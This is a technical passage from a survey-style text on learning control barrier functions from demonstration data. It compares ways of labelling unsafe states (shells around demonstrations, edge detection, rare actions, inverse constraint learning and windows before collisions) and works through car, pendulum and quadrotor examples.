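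Even a ball that avoids the failure set can contain states from which failure is unavoidable. Suppose the car from the earlier examples, which brakes at up to 5 m/s², passes through the state 3 m from the wall at 5 m/s during a demonstration. The car needs 2.5 m to stop, so this state is viable, but a state in the same ball, 2 m from the wall at the same speed, is not. The derivative condition has to keep that state out of the certified set. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, rely on the same intuition about balls and explicitly state its assumption that the expert always keeps some minimum distance from the unsafe boundary.

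Robey and colleagues advise that demonstrations should show how to move away from the unsafe set, because the derivative condition uses the expert's controls. Suppose instead that a recording ends with the car 50 m from the wall and still moving at 10 m/s, and that no other recording continues from there. The states just ahead fall in the shell and get unsafe labels, although the recorded control carries the car straight into them. With densely spaced samples, no function can meet all the constraints. A safe label earlier in the recording makes h positive, the derivative condition then keeps h from dropping below zero up to the edge of D, and the shell requires h to be negative just beyond. A recording should therefore end at rest, or in a state from which another recording continues.

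The radius ε is also hard to choose. At 20 m/s, a car that logs its state every 0.1 seconds travels 2 m between records. With ε = 0.5 m and only one recording, the balls do not touch, so parts of the shell lie in the gaps, on states that the car drove through. A larger ε closes the gaps but makes it more likely that a ball reaches into the wall. The balls also combine distance and speed, so someone has to decide how many metres count the same as 1 m/s.

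### "Unsafe" means "not demonstrated"

An unsafe label on a shell point means only that no expert came within ε of it. If nobody in the recordings drives faster than 10 m/s, a state at 11 m/s and 80 m from the wall may fall in the shell and be labelled unsafe, although the car could stop in about 12 m. Such false-unsafe labels shrink the certified set but don't invalidate its guarantee. They can also appear in unexpected places, as Robey and colleagues' first experiment shows.

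The system has two state variables, each with its own control, and the dynamics

x₁' = −x₁ + (x₁² + 1)u₁

x₂' = −x₂ + (x₂² + 1)u₂

The geometric safe set contains the states where neither variable exceeds 1. The expert follows three circles around the origin, with radii of about 0.27, 0.30 and 0.33. It also makes short radial runs towards these circles, from radius 0.47 inwards to 0.37 and from 0.13 outwards to 0.23. The states on the circles get safe labels, while those on the radial runs are used only for the derivative condition. D is an annulus with an inner radius of about 0.13 and an outer radius of about 0.47.

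A shell around a ring has two parts, one outside the ring and one in the hole, so Robey and colleagues place unsafe points on two circles, of radius 0.5 and 0.1. They require h to be at least 0.1 at safe points and at most −0.3 at unsafe ones, so h has to fall by 0.4 over a distance of about 0.17. The certified set they learn is a narrower ring, from radius 0.23 to 0.40, with about half the area of D.

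None of the points labelled unsafe in this experiment is dangerous. With both controls at zero, each variable decays to zero, so from anywhere in the geometric safe set the system drifts to the origin and stays there without failing. The hole in the ring is arguably the safest place, yet the certificate excludes it. At the inner edge of the certified ring, the safety filter has to push the system outwards, away from the origin, where it would otherwise come to rest. In simulation, trajectories that began well outside D also converged to the ring. Robey and colleagues take this as a sign that the smoothness imposed in training lets the certificate generalise, but it also shows how strongly the filter can keep a system to the behaviour the expert happened to demonstrate.

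Their remedy is to leave some undemonstrated regions unlabelled. Let F be a region inside the geometric safe set but outside the certified set, from which every path to a failure passes through the certified set. The hole in the ring is one example. A system that starts in F either stays in the geometric safe set, and so never fails, or enters the certified set, where the filter takes over. F therefore needs no points labelled unsafe. The condition applies to the full state, including speeds and angles, so a ring of demonstrated positions around a spot on the ground is not enough if the robot could cross it at a speed no expert demonstrated.

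Robey and colleagues use this idea for two aircraft that must stay at least 0.5 units apart. The state has six variables, two position coordinates and a heading for each aircraft. States in which the aircraft are far apart need no shell, because the aircraft cannot collide without first coming close. The unsafe points come from separations of up to 0.55, which cover the known collision region plus a 10% margin. Extra safe points come from separations between 1.5 and 2.5, whatever the headings. Those safe labels are correct because the aircraft have more than enough room to turn away. At the minimum speed of 0.1 and the maximum turn rate of 1, two aircraft that face each other can stay 0.5 apart if they start turning away at a separation of about 0.67.

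This experiment no longer relies on demonstrations alone, since its unsafe labels are geometric. An outer shell would have worked badly here because each run ended once the aircraft were far enough apart, while they were still flying, so the shell would have put unsafe labels directly in their path. From every starting position tested, the learned certificates kept the aircraft apart, whether the demonstrations came from a controller or from people playing a browser game.

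The construction also extends to systems whose state can jump, such as a walking robot whose joint velocities change abruptly when a foot lands. In *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data*, Lindemann, Hu and colleagues (2020) put one set of balls around states recorded in continuous motion, another around states recorded at jumps, and a single shell around both. At jumps, they replace the derivative condition with the simpler requirement that some control input takes the system to a state where h ≥ 0. *Learning Robust Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Uncertain Systems* (2021) uses the same balls for systems whose dynamics are only partly known.

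### The cost of the shell in many dimensions

The construction needs points close together everywhere in D and N, so the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for the grid solver. For a region of diameter r in d dimensions, Robey and colleagues put this number on the order of (r/ε)^d. They add that experts visit only a small part of the state space, which reduces r considerably. A smaller r means fewer points, but their number still grows exponentially with d.

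The shell also grows with dimension relative to the data it surrounds. If σ equals ε, the shell around a single isolated ball has three times the ball's volume in two dimensions, 63 times in six and 65,535 times in sixteen. Yang and Sibai therefore call uniform sampling near the boundary inefficient in high dimensions.

Uniform sampling works if N has a simple shape or if there is a quick way to test whether a point belongs to it, but Lindemann and colleagues say that in general neither holds. For a union of balls, however, the test is fairly simple, since a point is in the shell if its nearest demonstrated state is between ε and ε + σ away. Drawing a few shell points is therefore easy, and the main difficulty is covering the whole shell.

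### Finding the edge within the data

Lindemann and colleagues avoid sampling the shell by looking for the edge among the demonstrated states themselves. Their method uses reverse nearest neighbours:

1. For each demonstrated state, list its k nearest neighbours among the other demonstrated states.
2. For each state, count how many of these lists it appears in.
3. If the count is at or below a threshold, treat the state as a boundary point, relabel it unsafe and remove it from the safe set.

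With ten states evenly spaced along a line and k = 2, each end state appears in only one nearest-neighbour list, while every other state appears in two or three. A threshold of one therefore selects only the two end states.

"Unsafe" points are now states that the experts visited, whereas in the original construction the experts never came close to them. The relabelled states may be among the most useful in the dataset, because the states nearest an obstacle show how the expert got past it. For lane keeping in the driving simulator CARLA, Lindemann and colleagues set k to 200 and chose the threshold so that 40% of the safe states became boundary points. A boundary layer containing that many states can still be thin, because their car has only four state variables. If the data filled a four-dimensional box evenly, the outermost 40% would form a layer only about 6% of the box's width on each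 side. In sixteen dimensions, a layer of that thickness would contain 87% of the data.

The boundary points must also enclose D without gaps, or the system could leave D through one. Lindemann and colleagues suggest adding artificial points near the detected ones, which brings back some of the sampling the method was meant to avoid.

A state can also have a low count away from the edge of the data. When Yang and Sibai applied the method to an inverted pendulum whose controller steers it towards the origin, it marked states near the origin as boundary points and so labelled them unsafe. They do not explain why, but uneven density is a likely cause. Recordings that all lead to the origin make the data densest there. States in this dense region have one another as nearest neighbours, so a state just outside it appears in few nearest-neighbour lists and gets a low count, even with data on every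 side.

Castañeda and colleagues object that this kind of boundary detection does not scale to large datasets. The algorithm, as Lindemann and colleagues describe it, computes the distance between every pair of states. One of Castañeda and colleagues' datasets has 500,000 states, so a full table of distances would take about a terabyte at four bytes per entry. A faster neighbour search could avoid storing the table, but such searches lose much of their advantage as the state dimension grows.

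In *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, Qin, Weng and Gao (2022) label all the states their demonstrator visits as safe and look for unsafe states around them. The demonstrator is a neural network that has learned to follow a road. They draw candidate states uniformly from the state space and find each one's k nearest neighbours among the safe states, the unsafe states found so far and the other candidates. They discard a candidate if most of its neighbours are safe, and otherwise label it unsafe. They repeat this until they have enough unsafe examples. In their experiments, they use equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, either 10,000 or 20,000 of each.

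This vote depends on how dense each kind of point is nearby. Where the controller passed only a few times, the candidates can outnumber the visited states, so unsafe labels appear between states that the car drove through. The result also depends on how long the procedure runs. Unsafe examples accumulate just outside the data while the number of safe ones stays fixed, so the apparent edge of the safe region can move inwards with each round.

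Qin and colleagues argue that the samples need only trace the barrier's shape, not fill the whole space. Even so, for their two more realistic vehicle models they trained the barrier on just two variables, the car's distance from the centre of the road and its angle to it, partly because checking a barrier in more dimensions takes more computation. They also use the vote to correct mistakes. When a check finds a state near h = 0 from which h falls, they relabel it by the majority of its neighbours and retrain. Although the check uses the dynamics, the new label depends only on which group of points the state is closer to, so it doesn't show whether the car can avoid failure from there.

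### Labelling the results of rare actions

Castañeda and colleagues look for unusual actions instead of unusual states. They train a behaviour-cloning model, a network that predicts how likely the expert is to take each action in a given state. At each demonstrated state, they draw random actions and keep those whose predicted probability density is below a threshold. They simulate each of these actions for one time step and label the resulting state unsafe. A function trained on these labels is called an in-distribution barrier function because it is meant to keep the system within the distribution of the recorded data.

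Nobody has to describe a shell or search for an edge, and the unsafe points automatically lie close to the data. This mattered to Castañeda and colleagues because their states are codes that a network extracts from camera images, where it is hard to say what a shell would mean. In one simulation, a robot had to cross a room with an obstacle in the middle. It spent 46.7% of the time in collision or outside the room without the filter, and 0.28% with it. For a car in a corridor, the filter reduced the share of time in contact with a wall from 81% to 1.56%. A simpler filter that only forbade rare actions achieved at best 2.48% and 8.78% respectively, and it intervened more. Looking ahead through a barrier therefore helped, though Castañeda and colleagues say that their training does not guarantee invariance for any set.

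A safe action can be rare in the demonstrations. Suppose that every driver in the recordings brakes gently, at 2.5 m/s². Full braking at 5 m/s² never appears, so the model gives it a low probability. If a car at 90 m and 20 m/s brakes fully for a tenth of a second, it reaches 88 m and 19.5 m/s. That state gets an unsafe label, although it is safer than the one that gentle braking leads to.

The room experiment largely avoids this problem because Castañeda and colleagues applied random actions at every step and kept only the trajectories without a violation. When an action was missing from the data, it was usually because it led to a collision. Experts pursuing a goal also leave out many harmless actions because they don't need them.

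Dense demonstrations can also give the same state both labels. One step does not move the system far, so a rare action from one demonstrated state often leads to a state that another expert passed through. If a slower driver was doing 19.5 m/s at 88 m, that state is now labelled both safe and unsafe. The safe term pulls h up and the unsafe term pulls it down, each with a constant force. Apart from the derivative term, the result depends on which label has more total weight, which is set by how often each label occurs and how the designer weighted it.

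Yang and Sibai observed this overlap when they tested the method on a robot that had to get past a circular obstacle of radius 1. Their 150 demonstrations all passed close to the obstacle, and at its normal speed the robot moved only 0.1 per time step. The trained function did not recover the obstacle's shape accurately. Yang and Sibai expect less overlap in high dimensions, where a rare action is less likely to end at a state from another demonstration. The shell, by contrast, works best with few dimensions and dense data.

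Vishwakarma and colleagues take the unsafe examples from the learner itself. A robot tries to imitate an expert from recordings of states without actions, while a network learns a function h that is positive on the expert's states and negative on the robot's. They label all the robot's states unsafe, which they call a simplifying assumption. In a test without obstacles, they define unsafe states as those absent from the expert data. The unsafe labels fall where the robot actually goes, so the method doesn't need to cover a shell with unsafe examples. But as the robot gets better at imitating the expert, more of its states coincide with the expert's and carry both labels. They suggest moving the robot's safe states to the safe examples, but did not try this because it requires knowing which of those states are safe.

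## Inferring the unsafe region from what experts avoid

An expert may avoid a state because it is dangerous or because there is no reason to go there, and demonstrations alone don't show which. Inverse constraint learning tries to tell these cases apart by comparing the expert with a reference controller that pursues the same task but ignores safety. If the reference controller would have entered a state that the expert detoured around, the detour is evidence of a constraint. Some versions start from a reward function instead and work out how an unconstrained agent would maximise it.

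Suppose the reference controller for the car in front of the wall holds 20 m/s. The expert also holds 20 m/s for as long as possible, then brakes at the full 5 m/s² from 40 m. A simulation of the reference controller passes through the states at 20 m/s with 39 m, 20 m and 5 m to go, and then through states inside the wall. The expert visits none of these, so they can all be labeled unsafe without anyone specifying where the wall is. The label is correct even for the states well short of the wall, because the car can no longer stop from there.

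Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, applied this reasoning to a space divided into cells. Every cell on a demonstration must be safe. A trajectory that would have earned more reward than the expert's must pass through at least one unsafe cell, or the expert would have taken it. The method then searches for a way to label the cells safe or unsafe that satisfies both conditions.

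*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) proves conditions under which a trajectory with higher reward than the expert's must violate a constraint. The expert must be globally optimal and the simulated dynamics must be exact. If the simulation covers only a few steps, its score must also include the best reward the system could still safely collect afterwards. Without that term, a car that held 20 m/s until it was 30 m from the wall would score higher than the expert, even though it hadn't hit anything yet. Even when all the conditions hold, the proof shows only that some state on the alternative trajectory violates the constraint, not which one.

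### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, replace the cells with a constraint function c, which is high at states it forbids. Let J(π, r) be the expected total reward of a policy π, J(π, c) its expected total constraint cost, and π_E the expert's policy. Their problem is

minimise J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) over policies π, subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c) for every c in C

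where C is the class of constraint functions under consideration. The policy should earn as much as possible without incurring more cost than the expert under any function in C. Kim and colleagues solve this as a game between two players, who take turns:

- The policy player maximises J(π, r) while keeping the cost under the current c no higher than the expert's.
- The constraint player picks the c that maximises J(π, c) − J(π_E, c), averaged over all the policies so far.

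If c initially forbids nothing, the policy goes straight through any obstacle. The constraint player then raises c there, and the policy finds another route. If the expert also uses that route, raising c along it would penalize both the expert and the policy, so c stays low.

Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, one of the learned constraints yields a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint at most slightly more than the expert does. The guarantee applies to the policy's behaviour, not to the value of c at each state. Two constraints that differ only where the expert never goes can explain the demonstrations equally well. Kim and colleagues call exact recovery of the constraint "a red herring on realistic problems". That is reasonable if the aim is a good policy, but anyone using c to label states for a barrier function needs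 it to be right at every state they label.

With a single task, the constraint player can do well by forbidding everything the expert didn't do. Kim and colleagues therefore sum the game's payoff over several tasks with different rewards but the same dynamics and constraint. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with ten start and goal combinations. A constraint learned from one task contained spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate constraints and combining their outputs didn't work either. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

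Recovering the constraint exactly needs far more data. For a system with finitely many states and actions, one sufficient condition requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must limit what each expert does. No finite set of experts could meet that condition in a continuous state space.

### Turning the constraint into labels

Yang and Sibai adapt this game to train a control barrier function h. Their policy player is a safety filter around the reference controller, which spares them the reinforcement learning in Kim and colleagues' version. The inputs are the dynamics, the reference controller and the demonstrations, and the procedure is as follows:

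1. Set the constraint function c and the barrier function h to zero everywhere.
2. Simulate the reference controller from random starting states.
3. Label each simulated state unsafe if c(x) ≥ δ, and safe otherwise.
4. Train h on these labels.
5. Simulate the reference controller again, this time with the safety filter based on h.
6. Retrain c to separate the states from step 5 from the expert's states, and return to step 2. In the last round, stop after step 4.

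The loss in step 6 is

Σ over simulated states (1 − c(x))² + Σ over expert states (1 + c(x))²

It pulls c towards 1 where only the simulation goes and towards −1 where only the expert goes. Where both go, a sufficiently flexible network settles at

c(x) = (n_S − n_E)/(n_S + n_E)

where n_S and n_E are the local densities of simulated and expert states. The threshold δ is therefore a rule about proportions. With δ = 0.6, a state counts as unsafe if simulated states make up at least 80% of the training data around it. This avoids a problem with Castañeda and colleagues' rare-action method, which can give the same state both labels. Here the conflict is settled in c, and h receives one label per state.

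Retraining h in every round is slow, so until the last round Yang and Sibai replace the filter with a search over a grid of controls. Among the controls whose next state has c < δ, the search picks the one closest to the reference controller's choice.

### Why the result is the backward reachable set

The expert in the car example avoids hitting the wall, but comparing the expert with the reference controller marks as unsafe every state from which the car can't stop in time. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy et al., 2025) proves that this holds generally under ideal conditions.

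They begin with two experts who maximise the same reward. One must stay out of the failure set, and the other must stay out of the whole backward reachable set. Both have the same optimal policies. A policy that never fails can't enter the backward reachable set, because it would eventually fail from there. Conversely, a policy that stays out of the backward reachable set never fails, because that set includes the failure set. Safe demonstrations therefore can't reveal which of the two sets the expert had in mind. (If there are disturbances such as wind, the argument requires an expert who guards against the worst case. A less careful one could pass through the backward reachable set on a calm day.)

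The next step is to compare the expert with a learner that has no constraint. Let ρ_E(x) and ρ_0(x) be how often the expert and the learner visit x. With a logistic loss, the best possible classifier is

c(x) = log( ρ_0(x) / ρ_E(x) )

Qadri and colleagues assume that both agents maximise reward plus entropy, a term that favours random choices, so each visits every state its constraint allows. The learner then visits every state, while the expert visits all states except those in the backward reachable set. The ratio of learner visits to expert visits is infinite on that set and finite everywhere else, so one round recovers the set exactly.

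This requires a perfect solver, exact visit frequencies and an expert who covers the entire viability kernel. Qadri and colleagues concede that such coverage is hard to guarantee. Demonstrations of many tasks can provide this coverage instead, if the tasks share the same dynamics and constraint. Yang and Sibai cite the theorem as the basis for their labels, but their reference controllers don't act at random. Their simulations reach only the states those controllers lead to from random starting points, so the theorem describes an ideal case for their method but doesn't guarantee its results.

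Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle, using about 200 start-goal pairs. They compared the inferred sets with the exact backward reachable sets from a grid solver. One version of the car could reverse at a speed of 0.9, against disturbances of up to 0.6 along each axis, and its backward reachable set was barely larger than the obstacle. The other could reverse at only 0.1 and turned less sharply, so its set was much larger. In both cases the inferred set resembled the exact one, and they attribute the errors to limited coverage. They suggest that earlier researchers thought they were recovering the failure set because they mostly used agile systems, for which the failure set and the backward reachable set nearly coincide.

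The backward reachable set is the more useful of the two for training a barrier function, because its complement is exactly the set of states where a safe label is correct. However, the labels depend on how the demonstrator's system moves. At 20 m/s, demonstrations from a car that brakes at 5 m/s² put the boundary at 40 m. A lorry that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 66.7 m to stop, so reusing the labels for it gives every state between 40 m and 66.7 m a false-safe label. Reusing them for a sports car that brakes at 8 m/s² gives the states between 25 m and 40 m false-unsafe labels.

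Qadri and colleagues view transferring the constraint from an agile system to a less agile one more favourably, because they use it to train a policy. The policy search accounts for the new system's dynamics, so the policy learns to brake earlier. Labels don't adjust this way. A safer approach is to treat the inferred set as a failure set and recompute which states are viable for the new system. For the lorry, this gives the correct 66.7 m, though in other cases it can be too cautious.

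Qadri and colleagues also propose approximating the failure set itself by learning constraints from several systems and taking their intersection, but they haven't tested this. For the two cars above, the intersection would still extend 25 m from the wall at 20 m/s, so the method needs at least one very agile demonstrator.

### Inferred labels compared with true labels

Yang and Sibai tested their method on four simulated systems:

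- a robot that sets its velocity directly and must get past a circular obstacle, with 150 demonstrations;
- an inverted pendulum that must stay within a box of angles and angular speeds;
- a Dubins car, which moves at constant speed and can only steer, with a square obstacle and 100 demonstrations;
- a quadrotor with six state variables that starts tilted by about 72 degrees, close to the ground, and must recover and fly to a goal, with 60 demonstrations.

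As a control, they trained a barrier function on states sampled with the reference controller and labelled by the barrier function that had guided the expert. Comparing this control with their method isolates the effect of the inferred labels. For the Dubins car and the quadrotor, the "true" labels come from a neural barrier function, so they are a very good but inexact reference.

The table gives the collision rate and then the rate of reaching the goal. The "edge of data" column gives results for the method of Lindemann and colleagues, which labels the outermost demonstrated states unsafe.

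| System | Edge of data | Inferred labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-controlled robot | 0% / 9.8% | 0% / 80.6% | 0% / 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0% / 95.0% | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% |
| Dubins car | 69.3% / 6.4% | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 75.0% / 0% | 17.1% / 77.2% | 1.5% / 98.0% |

Castañeda and colleagues' rare-action method had a collision rate of 2.8% on the pendulum and 65.7% on the quadrotor, where it reached the goal in only 2.8% of runs.

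On the first three systems, inferred labels did almost as well as true ones. The velocity-controlled robot can stop on the spot, so it doesn't test whether the method finds states outside the obstacle from which failure is unavoidable. With inferred labels, nearly a fifth of its runs neither collided nor reached the goal. The figure was 13.8% with true labels, so most of that shortfall isn't due to inferring the labels.

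The quadrotor is a much harder test, and inferred labels led to eleven times as many collisions as true ones. The shortcut caused a good part of this increase. When Yang and Sibai instead retrained the barrier function in every round, collisions fell from 17.1% to 9.3% and success rose from 77.2% to 87.6%, though training took about 25% longer. They think the grid of controls was too coarse for this system. Even with the retraining, there were six times as many collisions as with true labels.

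Another experiment used the inferred constraint directly, checking one step ahead on the grid without training a barrier function. The quadrotor crashed in 32.1% of runs with the same grid as in training, and in 24.2% with a grid nine times as large. Training a barrier function on the labels therefore helped, even though the labels came from the same constraint.

The comparison with the two demonstration-only methods is somewhat uneven, since neither uses the reference controller. The experiment also suits inverse constraint learning unusually well, because each expert was the reference controller plus a safety filter and left the reference path only when the filter intervened. Human experts would leave it for many other reasons too.

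Yang and Sibai compared the labels themselves only by eye, on the pendulum. The rare-action labels overlapped again, the edge-of-data method had trouble near the origin, and the inferred labels were closest to the true ones. The inferred unsafe labels covered most of the failure set and states outside it that lead to failure.

The choice of states to label also matters. Yang and Sibai label states from simulations of the unfiltered reference controller, which enters both safe and unsafe regions. When they instead labelled states collected in earlier rounds for the velocity-controlled robot, collisions rose from 0% to 2.2%. They suspect that the inaccurate early constraints sent the simulations to states the robot doesn't encounter in use.

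### Choosing the threshold

The results depend heavily on the threshold δ. A high δ labels fewer states unsafe, which risks more false-safe labels, while a low δ risks more false-unsafe labels. Yang and Sibai used 0.6 for the velocity-controlled robot and the quadrotor, 0.4 for the Dubins car and 0.3 for the pendulum. They also varied δ on the robot and the Dubins car and found that a poor choice could noticeably increase collisions and reduce success.

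The paper recommends trying values of δ between 0 and 1 and keeping the one that does best on validation data. But counting collisions on validation data requires someone to recognise a collision, and the method is meant for cases where nobody can specify the failure set. Held-out demonstrations can show that δ is too low, because the constraint then marks expert states as unsafe, but they can't show that it is too high.

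Zhang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a different algorithm. They randomly perturb the expert's actions, simulate the results with a learned model, and keep the trajectories that seem to have higher reward than the expert's. In five simulated locomotion tasks, at least 92% of these trajectories contained a real violation. When they trained a constraint on these trajectories alone, it ranked an unsafe state above a safe one 78% of the time on average, but its threshold rejected every state in the test data on all five tasks.

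To fix the threshold, Zhang and colleagues added a loss based on the conditions that an optimal trajectory satisfies, which help show where a constraint limits the expert. The share of states that the combined constraint accepted was then within 12 percentage points of the correct share on average, compared with 53 points before. It was still too low on all five tasks, so the constraint rejected more safe states than it accepted unsafe ones.

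Labelling a whole trajectory unsafe because it contains a violation can also be wrong. In a hopping task with a limit on the angle of the foot joint, only 8% of the selected trajectories broke the limit at the first step, but 72% did at the last. Some early states may already have been in the backward reachable set, and others may have been safe. The benchmark's labels are geometric, so they can't be used to tell these states apart.

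### When avoidance has another explanation

Experts avoid many states that aren't dangerous. Suppose the driver in the car example prefers a comfortable stop and brakes at 2.5 m/s² from 80 m. The reference controller still holds 20 m/s, so comparing the two marks every state at that speed within 80 m of the wall as unsafe. The states between 40 m and 80 m are false-unsafe. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that an expert who leaves the reference path within the safe region makes the inferred unsafe set too large.

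Limited equipment can have the same effect. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes competent people whose control interface forces them to move a robot slowly and in separate stages, although the robot can make fast, coordinated motions. If the reference controller moves quickly, it passes through states that these people don't reach, so those states look forbidden.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to separate preferences from constraints. Their simulated experts cross a 36-cell grid in which water is forbidden. Some prefer grass and others prefer rocks. From 20 unlabelled trajectories, the algorithm groups the experts by preference and looks for cells that both groups avoid. It found the water, but it also marked several harmless cells that neither group had any reason to visit.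 Varied preferences help only if they lead at least one expert through each safe region. Yang and Sibai's demonstrations for a velocity-controlled robot stayed near the obstacle, so the constraint similarly marked distant open space as unsafe.

If the other reasons for a detour are known, it is possible to subtract them. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, consider robots that carry furniture together when only some of them know about an obstacle. If a robot uses a barrier-based safety filter, the change that the filter makes to its action satisfies

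u_safe − u_nom = λ ∇_u h

where u_nom is the action before filtering, λ is a positive number and ∇_u h is the gradient with respect to the action of h at the next state. The direction of the change shows where the obstacle lies, and the filter's constraint, which holds with equality when the filter intervenes, gives the distance. For a round obstacle of known size, a single observation can be enough to locate it, if the observer knows u_nom and the robot can accelerate in every relevant direction. But a robot may also change course to keep its distance from its partners. Nguyen and colleagues therefore check whether the formation alone explains the change before they infer an obstacle.

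All of these errors make the unsafe set too large, but a wrong reference controller can also make it too small. Suppose the reference controller for the car already brakes at 4 m/s² from 50 m. It never enters the backward reachable set, so the simulation reveals no states that the expert avoids. Every simulated state near the wall then looks like ordinary driving and gets a safe label, and the loss allows the barrier function to be positive everywhere. This does no harm while the car keeps the same controller, but if someone later installs a more aggressive one, the filter won't intervene.

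Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of an imperfect model of the expert's goal by replacing the true reward with a neural network trained to predict it. They then used the resulting constraint to train a policy. In a task that limited a four-legged robot's joint speeds, violations rose from about 15 to 89 per 1,000 steps. Training the network to also match the gradient of the true reward reduced violations to 67, but that correction requires knowing the true reward.

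## Extending a few labels to a large unlabelled dataset

Inferring constraints from experts only works if the experts avoid failure. Many logs come from drivers or controllers that sometimes crash, so they contain direct evidence of failure. The collisions in such a log are easy to find, as are some runs that ended well. The states leading up to each collision are harder to label, because the log doesn't record when the collision became unavoidable. The certificate has to capture this boundary between states from which the system can still avoid a collision and states from which it can't.

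### Marking the last k states before a collision

A common shortcut is to label the last k states before each collision unsafe and all earlier states safe. Suppose the car from the earlier examples, which brakes at up to 5 m/s², logs its state every 0.1 seconds, and the driver holds 20 m/s until it hits the wall. The crash becomes unavoidable 40 m from the wall, two seconds before impact, so the correct k is 20. With k = 5, the states between 10 m and 40 m get false-safe labels, and with k = 40, the states between 40 m and 80 m get false-unsafe labels.

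The correct k also depends on who was driving. All three drivers below approach at 20 m/s and hit the wall.

| Driver | Crash unavoidable from | Correct k |
|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | 40 m | 20 |
| Brakes at 5 m/s² from 39 m | 40 m | 34 |
| Brakes at 3 m/s² from 60 m | 10 m | 12 |

The driver who brakes fully, but a metre too late, slows down and so spends longer in states where the crash is unavoidable. The gentle driver could have stopped by braking harder at any point until 10 m from the wall. Using k = 20 for every driver puts 14 false-safe labels in the late driver's log and 8 false-unsafe labels in the gentle driver's. For a driver who never brakes, the correct window lasts v/(2a), so it grows from half a second at 5 m/s to three seconds at 30 m/s.

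In *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving*, Yang and Sibai (2024) labelled simulated videos of road accidents. They found the first frame of each collision by hand and labelled everything from that frame on unsafe. For the five frames before it, which span half a second, they labelled the states safe but the driver's controls unsafe. They counted the rest of the log as safe. They concede that a state so close to a collision may already be unsafe, and that earlier controls may have been unsafe too. At 20 m/s, a car travels only 10 m in half a second, so all five "safe" states would be false-safe labels for the braking car.

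The best barrier function trained on these labels detected 54% of the unsafe controls in the test data. A network that classified controls directly detected 92%, but it also rejected 73% of the safe ones. The test labels came from the same half-second rule, so these figures don't show how many of the truly dangerous controls either method would detect.

Researchers who build failure alarms for robot arms face a similar choice. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang et al., 2026) compares four ways to label a failed run: every step up to the failure, only a window before it, the window plus everything afterwards, or the entire run. On a simulated benchmark, labelling every step up to the failure and discarding the rest gave the best early warnings. This works for an alarm because the label only has to mean that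 this controller will go on to fail. Labels for a barrier function must instead show whether any controller could have avoided the failure. The same rule would wrongly label a car that later hits a wall as unsafe even when it was still a kilometre away and could have stopped.

*ReAP* (2026) avoids the window by giving step t of a failed run of T steps a risk of t/(T − 1), which rises steadily from 0 to 1. But the risk assigned to a state then depends on when the recording started. For a car driving at a wall at a constant 20 m/s, the risk 40 m from the wall is about 0.6 if the recording starts 100 m away and 0.8 if it starts 200 m away, so no single threshold marks the point of no return in both recordings.

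### Letting the networks label the uncertain states

Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, leave the window unlabelled instead. They label collision states unsafe and the states on collision-free runs safe. The nine states before each collision, 1.8 seconds in their simulations, go into an unlabelled set, and three networks then work out labels for them:

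- The barrier network is the function h that the method is meant to produce.
- The actor proposes a control for each state. Training pushes it towards the control whose next state has the highest h, with a penalty if that next state is unfamiliar.
- The rejection model decides what counts as familiar. It gives each state two scores, r₁ and r₂, and compares them with the thresholds c and 1 − c. With their setting of c = 0.1, a state passes only if r₁ > 0.1 and r₂ > 0.9.

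The method also needs a model of the robot's dynamics, which gives the next state x⁺ for any state x and control u. Training then goes as follows:

1. Train all three networks on the labelled states alone for the first tenth of the iterations, because early estimates of h are unreliable.
2. Draw a batch of labelled states and a batch of unlabelled ones.
3. For each unlabelled state x, compute the next state x⁺ under the actor's control.
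4. Label x safe if h(x⁺) > 0 and x⁺ is familiar. Otherwise label it unsafe.
5. Update the networks on both batches and return to step 2.

The new labels are temporary, since step 4 recomputes them whenever a state comes up again. If h were already a valid barrier function, every safe label from step 4 would be correct, because a state outside the failure set is viable if one step leads into the certified set. The unsafe labels are less well justified. Yu and colleagues reason that if the safest control doesn't pass the test, no other control will. But the actor may not have found the safest control, and even if it has, a safe path may pass through states that the log doesn't cover.

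The actor also supplies the control for the derivative term in the loss. Many earlier methods use the recorded control there, so every recorded control at a safe state has to satisfy the condition, although a control barrier function only requires that some control does. This is a serious problem when the log mixes careful and careless drivers. Using the actor's control prevents a careless driver's choice at a safe state from distorting h.

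The loss has no margins, so a function equal to zero everywhere satisfies every term, and training can fail by converging to it. Yu and colleagues saw h shrink towards zero, and they prevent this by dividing h by its average over a fixed sample of safe states.

### Why the next state has to be familiar

Suppose the log contains a car that drove into the wall at a constant 20 m/s, and the network has to label the state 30 m from the wall. The actor outputs full braking. After 0.2 seconds the car would be 26.1 m from the wall at 19 m/s, and it would need 36.1 m to stop. If no car in the log braked there, no data constrain h at that next state, and the network may well extrapolate a positive value from safe runs at lower speeds.

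Without the familiarity test, the state at 30 m now gets a false-safe label. The safe term raises h at 30 m and, because the network is smooth, at the nearby state at 26.1 m. When the state at 30 m comes up again, the wrong label therefore looks even better supported. Running the system would soon produce a crash that exposes the error, but a fixed log doesn't contain that crash.

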